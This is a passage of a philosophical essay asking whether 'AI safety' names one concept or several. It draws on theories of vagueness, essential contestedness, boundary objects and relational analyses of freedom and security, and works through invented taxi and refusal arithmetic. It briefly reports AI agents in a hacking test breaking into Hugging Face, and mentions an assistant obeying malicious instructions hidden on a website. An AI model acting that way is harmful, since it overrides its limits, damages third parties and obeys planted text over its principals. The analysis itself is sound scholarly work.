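Epistemicists believe that this happens at an exact number of grains, although we don't know what the number is. Likewise, Rekognition would become unsafe at an exact rate of false matches. If Amazon and the ACLU apply "safe" to the program differently, either one of them doesn't know where the boundary is or they are describing different things. Dobbe and colleagues associate this view with the idea that machines should learn people's preferences from their behaviour. A designer who accepts this view will respond to doubts about safety by gathering more information about those preferences. Dobbe and colleagues object that some behaviour is too rare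 to learn much from, and that observing the rest may require surveillance.

Ontic incomparabilists think that even someone who knew everything about the universe couldn't say where the heap ends, because nothing in the world favours one boundary over another. The paper connects this with value pluralism, the view that no single scheme can rank everything that people value. More data about preferences won't settle what is safe, so designers have to pay attention when people refuse a system altogether. Luke Stark, for example, compares face recognition to plutonium and wants regulation so strict that hardly anyone would use it. But designers can't learn from a refusal what to build instead.

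Semantic indeterminists hold that the boundary of a vague term is wherever a community of speakers agrees to put it. Persians and Romans could stop calling a shrinking pile of sand a heap at different points while agreeing on how much sand was left. A designer can then adopt a definition of fairness that works in her field and aim for outcomes that meet it, as researchers on algorithmic bias have done with many statistical measures. But she still has to decide what to do when one system affects two communities with different definitions.

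These links between theories of vagueness and approaches to design are fairly loose. Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, thinks we cannot find the exact boundary, so his view gives a designer no reason to look for it with more data. The two versions of the paper also classify one example differently. Both quote Mark Zuckerberg's guess that a mathematical law may govern whom people care about, but the 2019 version uses it to illustrate semantic indeterminism and the 2021 version uses it to illustrate epistemicism.

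Dobbe and colleagues prefer the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be "on a par". A banana and a doughnut are different kinds of breakfast, and perhaps neither is better. They don't seem exactly equal either, since a slightly nicer doughnut would not automatically be the better choice. Someone on a diet can still compare them and choose for a reason. Chang calls such decisions hard choices. Dobbe and colleagues think AI developers face many of them and should not make them alone. The people affected need ways to object before and after release, and to withdraw from the system if they can. Not building the system has to remain an option. For Rekognition, one choice is whether to treat it as a private product, with certificates stating which uses are forbidden, or as something like a public service, with an official body making sure that citizens' legal protections come first.

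This may be good advice, but it doesn't show that there are several concepts of safety. "Bald" is vague, yet two people who disagree about whether a man with thinning hair is bald still share the concept of baldness. They agree about the clear cases and about what would make him balder. Semantic indeterminism comes closest to supporting several concepts, because Amazon's engineers and the ACLU's lawyers could each have settled on their own standard. But then we would be counting two concepts because two communities have different rules, and each rule could be perfectly precise.

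### Can people argue forever about the same thing?

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie proposed that some concepts, including art, democracy and social justice, are "essentially contested". According to Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie's claim is that these concepts lead to disputes that are genuine even though they are endless and reason can't resolve them.

Safety looks like a good candidate for a concept whose meaning stays in dispute. When people call something safe, they are usually saying something in its favour, and they can weigh severity, probability and uncertainty differently without making a mistake. If there is no neutral way to set the weights, the argument may never end. People could infer that each side has its own concept.

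However, a dispute needs a shared subject. If the ACLU and Amazon simply meant different things by "safe", they would have nothing to dispute. Gallie's theory depends on this, because he wanted to explain how such disputes could be genuine. So if safety is essentially contested in his sense, it is one concept whose proper application people dispute. This fits the view of Bristow and colleagues that the rival camps in AI hold different conceptions of a common concept.

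Gallie knew that an endless argument might also come from confusing two concepts, so he required the parties to trace their use of the word back to an original example whose authority they all accept. Supporters of rival forms of democracy, for instance, may look back to the same popular revolutions. The original example for AI safety is less clear. An engineer might choose the long effort to prevent air crashes, but Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the concern with human extinction to the early study of self-regulating machines, when Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people. If the two camps share no example, safety fails Gallie's condition. There could then be two concepts, but the failure wouldn't prove it, because people can learn the word "dangerous" from snakes or from traffic and end up with the same concept.

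It's also doubtful whether any concept is essentially contested. Pennanen concludes that attempts to make a firm case that such concepts exist have arguably failed. A long argument may still be settled eventually, and it is hard for the people in it to tell whether it can't be settled or just hasn't been yet.

One weakness of the reply about a shared subject is that the subject is sometimes a word. Two sports journalists could agree on everything about a champion racehorse and still argue about whether it is an athlete. They would be arguing about how to use "athlete", which could matter a great deal if there were a prize for athlete of the year. Laws and research budgets now depend on the word "safety", so people have similar reasons to argue about who gets to use it. Their continued arguing doesn't show whether they started with the same concept.

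Some evidence suggests that the camps share goals as well as the word "safety". *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges that groups have clashed over priorities and solutions, but finds significant overlap in the outcomes they want. Some of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) similarly thought that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics have aligned goals but different methods. One said the difficulty was finding the right people to talk to. People can share goals without sharing a concept, and experts who agree to be interviewed about working across fields may be unusually optimistic about it. Still, this evidence makes it less likely that the two sides are just talking past each other.

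### Cooperation without agreement

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer introduced the idea of a boundary object in 1989. They had studied a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, where biologists, amateur collectors and trappers dealt with the same specimens for different reasons. Boundary objects are flexible enough to suit each group's needs but "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites", as quoted in *Towards Reference Architectures for Trustworthy Collaborative Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021). They let groups work together without adopting a single perspective. *Policy Scan and Technology Strategy Design methodology* (2018) describes adopting one as often impossible or impractical.

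A word can also help people cooperate without agreeing on what it means. If engineers, civil-rights lawyers and defence officials each understand "AI safety" through their own work and can still cooperate, they may have several concepts and one useful label. This is the only one of the arguments whose direct conclusion is that there are several concepts.

Wang applies the idea to American policy. In the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, safety is largely about preventing unintended harms, including discrimination, from ordinary use of a system. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed shortly after Wang wrote, was mainly about models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. Wang points out that a model could count as safe under either document and unsafe under the other. He concludes that the two documents define safety in fundamentally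 different ways.

That doesn't follow. A building can pass a fire inspection and fail an earthquake inspection, but the inspectors share a concept of a safe building and check for different dangers. A supporter of SB 1047 could likewise accept that discrimination is a safety problem but think that other laws should deal with it. We would have better evidence of a second concept if she said that a hiring program was perfectly safe, however badly it discriminated, because it couldn't kill anyone. Even then, she might be recommending that everybody use the word more narrowly rather than reporting what she means by it.

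Wang's example from national security has a similar problem. Wang argues that American restrictions on exports of advanced chips are mostly about competition with China, but also appeal to people who fear human extinction, because they limit who can build the most powerful systems. Groups with different concerns are cooperating here, but people often support the same policy for different reasons without using its terms in different senses. For example, a cyclist and an asthmatic can both vote for less traffic and mean the same thing by "traffic".

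Star worried that people were using her term for anything open to interpretation, according to *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026). "Safety" is a boundary object in that weak sense, but so are "freedom" and "quality", and we learn little from this about how many concepts each word expresses. In the stricter sense, a boundary object must also keep a common identity. Wang accepts something like this when he says the communities share a loose common understanding. So even if he is right, we may have several detailed concepts and a vaguer one that everybody shares. It is then partly a matter of choice whether we call the detailed ones concepts or conceptions. But people with rival conceptions are trying to spell out the same idea, whereas the users of a boundary object may have no interest in one another's versions.

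This kind of cooperation can hide differences in what people mean by "safe". *AI Safety* (2024) notes that the term is attractive because almost everybody would like AI to be safe, but suggests that some people may understand it as quality control and others as protection against hackers. It also warns that harm built into the way institutions work could pass as "safe" as long as nobody can easily see it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could kill everyone, told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that preventing this and making sure that banks' AI systems give fair loans should have different names. But he was talking about names for projects, and two projects can need different names even if "safe" means the same in both.

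A shared label can also give one group more influence than the others over the work done under it. Lazar and Nelson, in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), observe that major AI companies were said to be investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They consider the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and call for a "sociotechnical" approach. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar's research group explains that this means studying a technical system's risks as part of the wider social systems it belongs to.

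"AI Safety on Whose Terms?" argues that only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. This criticises the technical agenda for failing at something its supporters also want, so it makes most sense if both sides mean roughly the same thing by safety. The title could suggest that each group has its own concept, but the argument doesn't need this, and the title's question can be read as one about who sets the priorities.

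That question matters even if there is only one concept. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report an argument by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, based on a result he proved with Simon Zhuang. If someone cares about several independent things but gives a machine a goal that mentions only some of them, then under mild assumptions, a machine that keeps pursuing that goal will eventually make things arbitrarily bad for her, because it improves what the goal mentions at the expense of what it leaves out. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that the mathematics is the same if the things left out matter to other people, who then end up worse off than before. For example, if a company trains its chatbot only to please users and avoid lawsuits, the goal leaves out the savings of a man who has never used it. As members of the audience noted, the result may not hold if the things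 people care about are not independent, and in real systems they often aren't. A chatbot that refuses to write a fraudulent letter because the company fears a lawsuit also protects the man's savings.

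## Does asking "safe for whom, and from what?" leave one concept or many?

A chatbot can be safe for the people who use it and unsafe for a man who has never heard of it, and nobody who says so contradicts herself. The relational analysis of safety starts from this observation. It treats "safe" as short for "safe for someone, from something, in some setting". It is the main attempt to reconcile unifiers, who think there is one concept of safety, with pluralists, who think there are several, because it combines a single relation with a great many ways of completing it. Written out, the schema is:

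In setting *c*, system *x* is safe for party *p* with respect to harms *H* if the risk of *H* to *p* is below threshold *t*.

For the woman who asked a chatbot about her medication, *p* is herself and *H* is bad medical advice. For the company, *p* is the company itself and *H* is lawsuits, and for the defrauded man, *p* is himself and *H* is fraud. All three could be right, since the risk of bad advice to her can be low while the risk of fraud to him is high.

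### Freedom as a relation with three places

Philosophers have had a similar argument about freedom. In 1958 Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative liberty from positive liberty. A person has negative liberty when nobody interferes with what she might do, and positive liberty when she governs or fulfils herself. MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, replied that freedom is "always one and the same triadic relation", in which an agent is free from some obstacle to do or become something.

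When a speaker mentions only one or two of the three parts, the audience supplies the rest. Free beer is beer that people may drink without the usual obligation to pay. "Freedom from hunger" leaves the third part unstated, but MacCallum points out that the politicians who promised it wanted to remove the economic and political barriers that kept people from getting enough food. They did not want to stop dieters or hunger strikers from going hungry.

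If MacCallum is right, people who seem to have rival concepts of freedom really disagree about what can fill the three places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes a smoker who is driving to the tobacconist's and will probably miss a train to an important appointment. She seems free because nobody is blocking the road, but one could reply that the real agent is her rational self, that her craving is an obstacle, and that she is not free to catch the train. The two descriptions differ about what a person is and what can get in her way. MacCallum thinks this doesn't require two concepts of freedom, just as "to the left of" keeps the same meaning whether we are talking about an apple and an orange or about their seeds.

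The argument carries over easily to safety. Someone who worries about passengers and someone who worries about pedestrians put different people in the place of *p*, but "safe for" can mean the same to both. Another reason to believe this, which MacCallum does not give, is that anyone who understands "safe" and "hedgehog" will understand "safe for hedgehogs" the first time she hears it. If each change to *p* produced a new concept, she would have to learn "safe for hedgehogs" separately, as she had to learn the two meanings of "bank".

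MacCallum himself claims something weaker. He says his thesis is about what makes talk of freedom intelligible, not about how people talk. He recommends assuming "at least provisionally" that all the parties share a concept, because this directs attention to what they disagree about. He admits that some disputes over obstacles could be described as being about what "freedom" means, and says only that there is no decisive reason to describe them that way. This is a good reason to use the schema when two people are arguing about a chatbot's safety, but it isn't evidence that they shared a concept before they used the schema.

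Skinner (2002), in *A Third Concept of Liberty*, argues that one idea of freedom does not fit MacCallum's formula. For the Victorian philosopher T. H. Green, a person is free when she has realised her ideal of herself, whereas the formula describes only her being free to realise it. MacCallum's followers could say that Green was muddled or was talking about something else, but Skinner finds the view coherent, although he doesn't hold it. His summary of it mentions overcoming the obstacles to our full potential, which brings it closer to MacCallum's formula than he allows, though succeeding at something is still different from being free to succeed.

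"Safe" has a similar use. If a drunk driver reaches her house without a scratch, we say that she got home safe, although the drive was not safe. Here "safe" means that no harm happened, whatever the risk was, and the schema doesn't cover that. A unifier has to admit this second sense, and confusing the two can cause trouble, for instance when a company infers from a year without accidents that the risk was low. But the second sense does not help the pluralist much. It applies to users and strangers alike, so it does not explain why people who worry about users disagree with people who worry about strangers.

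### Baldwin on the kinds of security

Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, made a similar argument about international politics. Many writers of the time wanted to add economic security, environmental security and other kinds to the traditional concern with military attack. Baldwin thought most of them were revising the list of things governments should worry about without changing the concept of security.

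He began with Arnold Wolfers's 1952 definition, the absence of threats to acquired values, and changed it to "a low probability of damage to acquired values". The new wording covers earthquakes. A building code doesn't prevent an earthquake, but it makes houses less likely to fall on people.

Baldwin thinks two questions, security for whom and security for which values, are enough to define the concept. A government choosing a policy also has to ask how much security it wants, from what threats, by what means, at what cost and over what period. The period matters because a high fence and a fierce dog may protect a man from his neighbours this year, while making friends with them may work better in the long run. Baldwin doesn't expect scholars to answer all seven questions every time, but thinks they will usually have to say whose security they mean, for which values, how much of it and against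 which threats. On this view, economic security and military security are different forms of one thing, as voting power and military power are different forms of power.

This division leaves the threshold out of the definition. Baldwin treats "How much?" as a question for people who have limited resources and other uses for them. He objects to writers who reserve "security" for vital interests, because nobody can then ask whether a small gain in security is worth the resources it takes. A similar objection applies to letting *t* depend on the benefits, as the case of the firefighter showed. A unifier who follows Baldwin could take as basic the comparison that the risk of *H* to *p* is lower with one system than with another, and leave *t* for people to decide afterwards.

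Barry Buzan, another scholar of international relations, described contradictions within the concept of security, such as the one between the security of a state and that of its citizens. Baldwin answers that a state's pursuit of security may clash with a citizen's, but that this is a fact about states and citizens, not a problem with the concept. That seems right, but it only removes one argument for several concepts, since distinct concepts such as liberty and equality can clash too.

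Like MacCallum, Baldwin does more than report what people mean. He says he wants to improve on current usage, and he is willing to depart from it where people call something a security issue just to say that it is important. So both models for the relational analysis are partly conceptual engineering. They give us good reasons to talk about safety this way, but weaker reasons to think that we already do.

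### What a bridge has to be safe against

Engineers cannot avoid the question "safe from what?" In *Safe Design*, Hansson asks it about bridges. Everyone expects the designer to make sure that the bridge will not fall down. But people also climb on the arches, dive into the water, throw things at passing ships and commit crimes in the dark corners, and some jump to their deaths. Designers have not traditionally been responsible for most of this. Hansson sees a case for asking more of them, since they can often solve problems that later users can hardly solve, but also a case against it, since they cannot foresee everything that people will do on a bridge.

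In the schema's terms, the same bridge can be safe for lorry drivers with respect to collapse and unsafe for a ship's crew with respect to falling bricks. The schema doesn't cover what the designer is responsible for, and that question can easily distort how people fill in *H*. MacCallum noticed similarly that people who think an interference with freedom is legitimate tend to conclude that it isn't an interference. If a bridge has low railings and somebody jumps, the designer may be blameless, but the bridge may still be unsafe for people in despair. A company that wants to leave fraud out of its chatbot's safety record may be making the same mistake, by confusing whether the man suffered harm with whether the company is to blame.

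Hansson also mentions that drivers whose cars have better brakes have been known to drive faster or brake later. This makes the setting *c* harder to specify in advance, because the car can change how people behave. If drivers use their better brakes to go faster, they may end up no safer, and a cyclist on the same road may be worse off. So anyone who applies the schema has to say whether *c* is the road before or after people adjust to the new brakes.

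### Two taxis

Suppose a city has to choose between two self-driving taxi systems, A and B. The users are the passengers, and the bystanders are everyone else on the street. In every 10,000 journeys, A injures 2 users and 8 bystanders, while B injures 6 users and 3 bystanders. These figures are invented. All the injuries are equally bad, and the records are long enough to trust the rates.

A is safer for users and B is safer for bystanders. If every injury counts the same, B is safer overall, with 9 injuries against 10. But suppose that an injury to a user counts *w* times as much as an injury to a bystander. Then A is safer overall only if

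2*w* + 8 < 6*w* + 3

which means that *w* must be greater than 1.25. At exactly 1.25 the systems come out level, at 10.5 each. Someone who believes that a taxi company owes special care to its paying customers might set *w* at 2, and A would win by 12 to 15. Someone who believes that bystanders deserve more protection, because they never agreed to the risk, might set it at 0.5, and B would win by 6 to 9.

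On the unifier's reading, "safe" means the same relation in both cases, with "for whom" and "from what" filled in differently, and the only dispute is about how to combine the results. Suppose the Smiths have taller parents and the Joneses have taller children. If asked which family is taller, we could compare the averages or the tallest members, or refuse to answer, but nobody would conclude that "tall" has several meanings.

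The pluralist replies that how we add up injuries is a moral question, unlike how we add up the Smiths, which is a matter of convenience. Möller's steel cables, which saved drivers but killed motorcyclists, raised the same problem. In *Safety and security*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron asks what it means for a whole population to be secure. Thomas Hobbes wanted the sovereign to provide for the welfare of as many people as possible for as long as possible, which suggests that only the total matters. Waldron asks whether security might instead be a basic right, so that everyone should have at least a minimum of it, or a good that governments should distribute justly.

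These approaches can give different answers about the taxis. Suppose that each user makes one journey a day, every journey passes forty bystanders, and each bystander meets one taxi a day. With A, a user's risk is 2 in 10,000 a day, and a bystander's is 0.2 in 10,000, because the 8 injuries are spread over 400,000 encounters. With B, the figures are 6 and 0.075. B still causes fewer injuries in total, but a rule that nobody may face a risk above 3 in 10,000 a day permits A and forbids B.

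The answer changes again for a woman who lives beside a taxi rank and meets a hundred taxis a day. Her daily risk is about 20 in 10,000 from A and 7.5 in 10,000 from B. Both systems now break the rule, and A breaks it by more. So if *p* is "bystanders", we have to say whether we mean the whole group, a typical member or the member in most danger.

If a third system injured 2 users and 3 bystanders in the same number of journeys, anyone who cares at all about each group would consider it safer than both A and B, however they weighted the two groups. But no ranking of A against B is neutral between users and bystanders. Counting all injuries equally is also a moral position, though a popular one.

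This doesn't yet give us two concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, claims about "overall freedom" face the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide how to count a person's options and whether to weight them equally. Ronald Dworkin and, in his later work, John Rawls took claims about maximal or equal freedom to be shorthand for claims about whether people have an adequate list of particular liberties. MacCallum also distrusted the bare question of whether somebody is free. He imagined a town that requires pedestrians to use crossings but gives them right of way over cars there. A pedestrian loses the freedom to cross wherever he likes and gains the freedom to cross without giving way, and we learn nothing about either by asking whether he is simply "free".

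A city could treat safety the same way by publishing separate figures for users and bystanders and no longer calling any taxi system "safer overall". It would still have to choose a system, but it would be open about deciding whom to protect.

The pluralist's better argument is that the standards may change with the party. Suppose the city allows 7 injuries to users in every 10,000 journeys, because users chose to ride, but only 2 injuries to bystanders. B injures 6 users and 3 bystanders, so it is now safe for users but unsafe for bystanders, even though it injures more users. The relevant harms may change too. A user could reasonably count being left in a strange part of town at night, which the taxi can't do to a bystander. In MacCallum's example, we test whether the seeds are to the left of the other seeds the same way we tested the apple and the orange, but with the taxis, changing the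 party seems to change the test.

Whether it does depends on where the 7 and the 2 came from. If the city applied one rule, such as that the limit must be stricter for people who have not agreed to the risk and gain less from it, then there is a single standard with different results for different people, just as one tax rule produces different bills. If the city instead negotiated the first figure with the taxi company and the second with a residents' association, no rule connects the two, and the pluralist's position is stronger. Even so, both negotiations were about the same quantity, the risk of injury, and if Baldwin is right to keep "how much?" out of the definition, we can infer nothing about the concept from varying limits. The harms are harder to leave out of the definition, because nobody can compare two risks without saying what they are risks of.

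### Is the schema too thin?

The schema has some content, so it doesn't reconcile the two sides merely by fitting everything. It makes some inferences valid and blocks others. A taxi that is safe by a strict limit is also safe by a looser one. If the combined risk of injury and robbery to a passenger is below *t*, then so is the risk of injury alone. But a taxi that is safe for passengers may not be safe for cyclists, and a system that does what its makers intended may not be safe.

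However, many properties other than safety fit the schema. A raincoat is waterproof if the wearer's risk of getting wet is low enough, a clinic's records are confidential if the patients' risk of exposure is low enough, and a restaurant is dependable if its customers' risk of a dull meal is low enough. "The restaurant is safe" means that its food won't make anyone ill, although the unifier could point out that people also call a dependable restaurant "a safe choice". Ordinary speakers evidently restrict *H* in some way that the schema does not. Baldwin raises the same problem for security, warning that if it covers threats to everything a state values, it becomes almost the same as the national interest and virtually useless for distinguishing policy aims.

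The schema may also leave something out. Waldron calls the view that security is only a matter of staying alive and uninjured the "pure safety conception", and he finds it too shallow. People who survive by cowering in sealed rooms have lost the life they wanted to protect. People also want to be free from fear, and to count on their safety when they make plans. The schema can accommodate the first two points by including fear and the loss of ordinary life in *H*. Baldwin similarly allows peace of mind as one of the values that security can protect.

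Being able to count on safety is harder to fit in, because the lack of it isn't just another harm on the list. What the encyclopedia calls the republican view of freedom offers a parallel. On this view, a slave is unfree even if her master always leaves her alone, because he could interfere whenever he liked. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the negative view, reply that people under someone's arbitrary power are more likely to suffer interference, so probability already explains why they are less free. Philip Pettit and Skinner answer that freedom requires interference with impunity to be impossible, not just improbable.

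A chatbot might keep its users' secrets only because the company's current owner is a decent man. The risk of disclosure could still be below any threshold we choose, and under the schema the chatbot would then be safe for its users. Someone who disagreed would be requiring more than low risk for safety, though she might prefer to say that the users are safe but not secure.

Unifiers could deal with most of these difficulties by moving them out of the definition, as Baldwin does with cost. Waldron, discussing irrational fear, warns against defining concepts just to avoid difficult questions. A unifier who leaves out the thresholds, the weighting of parties and the need for assurance might end up with one concept of safety because she has removed everything people disagree about.

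So she needs to add to the schema an account of which harms can go in *H*, and it has to pass Aristotle's one-rule test. Injury is easy to include, lost savings are a little harder, and an insulting answer from a chatbot is harder still. She also has to find a rule that sets the threshold given the party and the setting, or else explain why thresholds don't belong to the concept. Without these additions, each group can fill in the schema with its own idea of safety.

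The pluralist has the opposite problem, since she may end up with far too many concepts. If every new party and every new kind of harm produced a new concept, ten parties and ten kinds of harm would give us a hundred, and nobody in the AI debate believes that. She needs a reason to stop at two or five. It would help her to find people who reject a filling altogether rather than merely attending to a different one. Suppose an engineer agreed that A injures 8 bystanders in every 10,000 journeys and that this was terrible, but still said that it had nothing to do with whether A was safe. The engineer might have a concept of safety that applies only to users, or she might just be describing what her department is responsible for. One way to find out would be to ask her whether the street outside her house is safe to walk along.

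## What changes when the people protected are users, developers or the public?

The phrases "user safety" and "public safety" name different protected parties, which take the place of *p* in the relational schema. People who use the two phrases usually also have different dangers in mind, and different people decide how much danger is too much. It helps to separate three roles: the protected party, who might suffer the harm; the source of danger, the person or thing that might cause it; and the judge, who decides which risks are acceptable.

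Users, developers and the public can each need protection, pose a danger, or act as judge of what is safe. A user needs protection when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, poses a danger when asking it for fraudulent letters, and acts as judge when deciding to carry on after reading a warning. A developer wants protection from lawsuits, poses a danger when it releases a faulty product, and acts as judge when it writes the rules for its chatbot. Members of the public can be victims of fraud, but they can also endanger users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that follows malicious instructions hidden in a website. The public acts as judge through courts, regulators and elections.

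The woman who asks about her medication is at risk from the chatbot's mistakes, and she can largely judge for herself whether that risk is acceptable, since she can check the answers or stop asking. The man was defrauded by one of the chatbot's users, and nobody asked him whether the risk was acceptable. The person protected, the source of the danger and the judge of the risk all differ between the two cases, which may be why "user safety" and "public safety" can seem like different concepts.

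We can check this by changing one role at a time. Changing the protected party doesn't seem to give "safe" a new meaning, as we saw with "safe for hedgehogs". If the man is still the victim but the source of danger changes, so that his bank's own software sends his savings to the wrong account by mistake, he loses just as much. Yet many engineers would call this a safety failure and the fraud a security failure. If a regulator approves the chatbot instead of the company doing so, the regulator may set a stricter limit on the same risk.

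### Whose instructions and whose interests

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives three goals: to release models that empower developers and users, to prevent those models from seriously harming "users or others", and to maintain the company's "license to operate". In the Model Spec's overview, OpenAI explains the last goal as protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI uses "developers" to mean the outside programmers and businesses that build products on its models.

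The phrase "users or others" is a small piece of evidence that safety is a single concept, because one use of "harm" covers both groups without sounding like a pun. OpenAI lists protecting itself as a separate goal, so at least here it doesn't treat a lower risk of lawsuits as a kind of safety.

OpenAI acknowledges that the goals can conflict, and it handles conflicts with a "chain of command". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the order of authority since September 2025 has been, from highest to lowest, root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come from OpenAI, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Guidelines are defaults about matters such as tone, and almost any instruction can override them.

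This order determines whose instructions prevail, not whose interests count most. Users rank below outside developers, but some root rules exist to protect users. One, added in October 2025, discourages the model from behaving in ways that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on it. Users aged 13 to 17 have further protections, which OpenAI clarified again in August 2026. The defrauded man has no place in the order because he never gave the chatbot an instruction. The rules against causing serious harm are still partly for people like him, who need that protection because they can't speak up in the conversation that harms them.

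Two of OpenAI's examples suggest how the interests fit together. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should refuse, whatever the user wants. If a user asks the model to "roast" him, or insult him for fun, it should generally do so, even though a lower-ranking policy tells it not to be abusive. A single principle would explain both results, namely that users can waive their own protections but not other people's. The policy against abuse protects the user who asks to be roasted, whereas a bomb endangers others. OpenAI makes exceptions to this principle, because a lonely user cannot waive the rule about emotional reliance, and OpenAI judges that risk on the user's behalf.

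The public's interests don't always take priority either. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model first makes the user justify the business ethically. Smoking harms many people, but OpenAI mostly reserves its hard rules for catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, illegal acts and attempts to undermine the chain of command. It also says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. Otherwise, it argues, the company would be ruling on moral questions for everybody. A critic could reply that OpenAI already does this whenever it writes a hard rule. OpenAI's answer is to keep such rules few and publish them so that people can object. Anyone at the company can propose a change and outsiders can send comments, but OpenAI's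 staff approve the final text.

### Refusing a request

A chatbot can protect strangers by refusing to help a user, but it will often refuse users who mean no harm. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss phishing emails, which trick people into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The text of such an email may be ordinary, such as a reminder about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is on the web page or in the attachment, which the model never sees. So a model could refuse every phishing email only by refusing to write any emails, even for people with an honest reason to want one.

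We can make the conflict more exact. Suppose a model receives many requests that it can't tell apart, and a fraction *f* of them come from fraudsters. Let *d* be the average harm to strangers that refusing one fraudster prevents, and let *b* be the cost of refusing one honest user. Refusing all the requests does more good than harm only if

*f* × *d* > (1 − *f*) × *b*

If one request in a thousand comes from a fraudster, refusing prevents more harm than it causes only if *d* is more than 999 times *b*. Since *d* is only the harm that a refusal prevents, if nine fraudsters in ten would write the email themselves, each fraud would have to do almost 10,000 times as much harm as a refusal does to an honest user.

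This helps explain why Narayanan and Kapoor treat sexual images differently. As with emails, a model has no way to determine which requests are harmful, in this case because it lacks information about whether the person in the picture consented, so it can refuse the bad requests only by refusing them all. But they consider a blanket refusal to produce nude images worthwhile because honest users would lose much less (*b* is smaller) than if the model stopped writing emails.

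The calculation also assumes that equally bad harms to strangers and users count the same. As with the two taxi systems, people could agree about what the losses are and still give extra weight to either group.

### Watching the users

A company can also answer requests and look for misuse afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is much easier than building safety into the model. Someone reviewing an account may have hundreds of queries to examine, while the model has only one, and a past attack can be evidence of what the user intended. The risk of losing an account or being prosecuted may also deter some attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who hosts a model should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

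The measures can include banning a user's other accounts and trying to detect and stop attempts to open new ones, according to The AI Brief's copy of an OpenAI post, *Our commitment to community safety*.

Monitoring spares honest users whom a model would have refused, but it also means that somebody may read honest users' conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss this loss of privacy, but they say that patient human analysis is better than automatic checks at recognising malicious use. If they are right, the most effective monitoring may also be the most intrusive. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of a possible compromise, a system called Clio. Anthropic says that Clio analyses how people use its models while preserving their privacy, and that it can uncover coordinated misuse that would be invisible in any single conversation.

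In this case the roles overlap. The woman with the medication is a possible victim, because her questions reveal an illness she may want to hide from her employer. The people doing the monitoring also see her as a possible source of danger, since they can't rule her out until they have looked. The company puts her privacy at risk to protect the public, and it also decides whether that protection justifies the risk.

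Whether this is a conflict between her safety and the public's depends on what counts as harm. If her employer finds out and dismisses her, most people would say she has been harmed. If an analyst reads her questions and forgets them, she may have a complaint about her privacy but not about her safety. A rule for what can go in *H* would have to settle this, and people could reasonably disagree about it while meaning the same thing by "safe".

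### Protecting the company

OpenAI is unusually open about wanting to protect itself, a goal that was already in the first version of its Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, restates one of the company's aims as a rule against reflecting poorly on OpenAI and compares it to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots should preserve themselves.

A restriction can serve the company and the public together. Refusing to reproduce a copyrighted book protects the author's income and protects the company from a lawsuit. But a company can also benefit from a restriction that does more harm than good to everyone else. Suppose again that one request in a thousand is from a fraudster, and that refusing him prevents harm to strangers worth 500 times *b*. Refusing everybody then does more harm than good, because the 999 honest users together lose 999 times *b*. If refusing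 the fraudster also saves the company from bad publicity worth 600 times *b*, and the company adds this to the harm to strangers, the total is 1,100 times *b*, which is enough to favor refusing everybody. The company can truthfully say that its refusals protect strangers. But it would not have refused for their sake alone, and honest users who needed an email are refused so that the company can avoid bad publicity.

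The company's interests can also make the public less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how this can happen in red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. If testers find that a model gives out dangerous information, the developer can fix the answer and avoid bad press, so it has a reason to look hard. But if they find that criminals could use the model as one part of a hacking operation, there may be nothing in the model to fix. The developer would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a product that criminals could use, so it is better off not knowing. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want third parties to lead such tests, though they warn that outside groups and their funders can also be biased.

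Hardly anyone who calls a chatbot safe means that it is unlikely to get its maker sued, although people do say that a company is "safe from lawsuits". The company's interest is therefore a poor candidate for a second concept of AI safety. It is more often a motive for the company's decisions about other people's safety.

### An intrusion with no user

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the break-in that August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, as did METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

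Hugging Face was a third party to the test. OpenAI set up the test and so decided what risks to take, and the danger came from the agents. No customer had made a request that the agents should have refused, and there was no suspicious account to close. Defining safety as protecting users would imply that this intrusion wasn't a safety failure, which seems absurd.

If the test was meant to prevent harm by finding out how dangerous the agents were, it may count as AI safety research under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's criterion, but it was still unsafe for Hugging Face.

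### Can a model be safe by itself?

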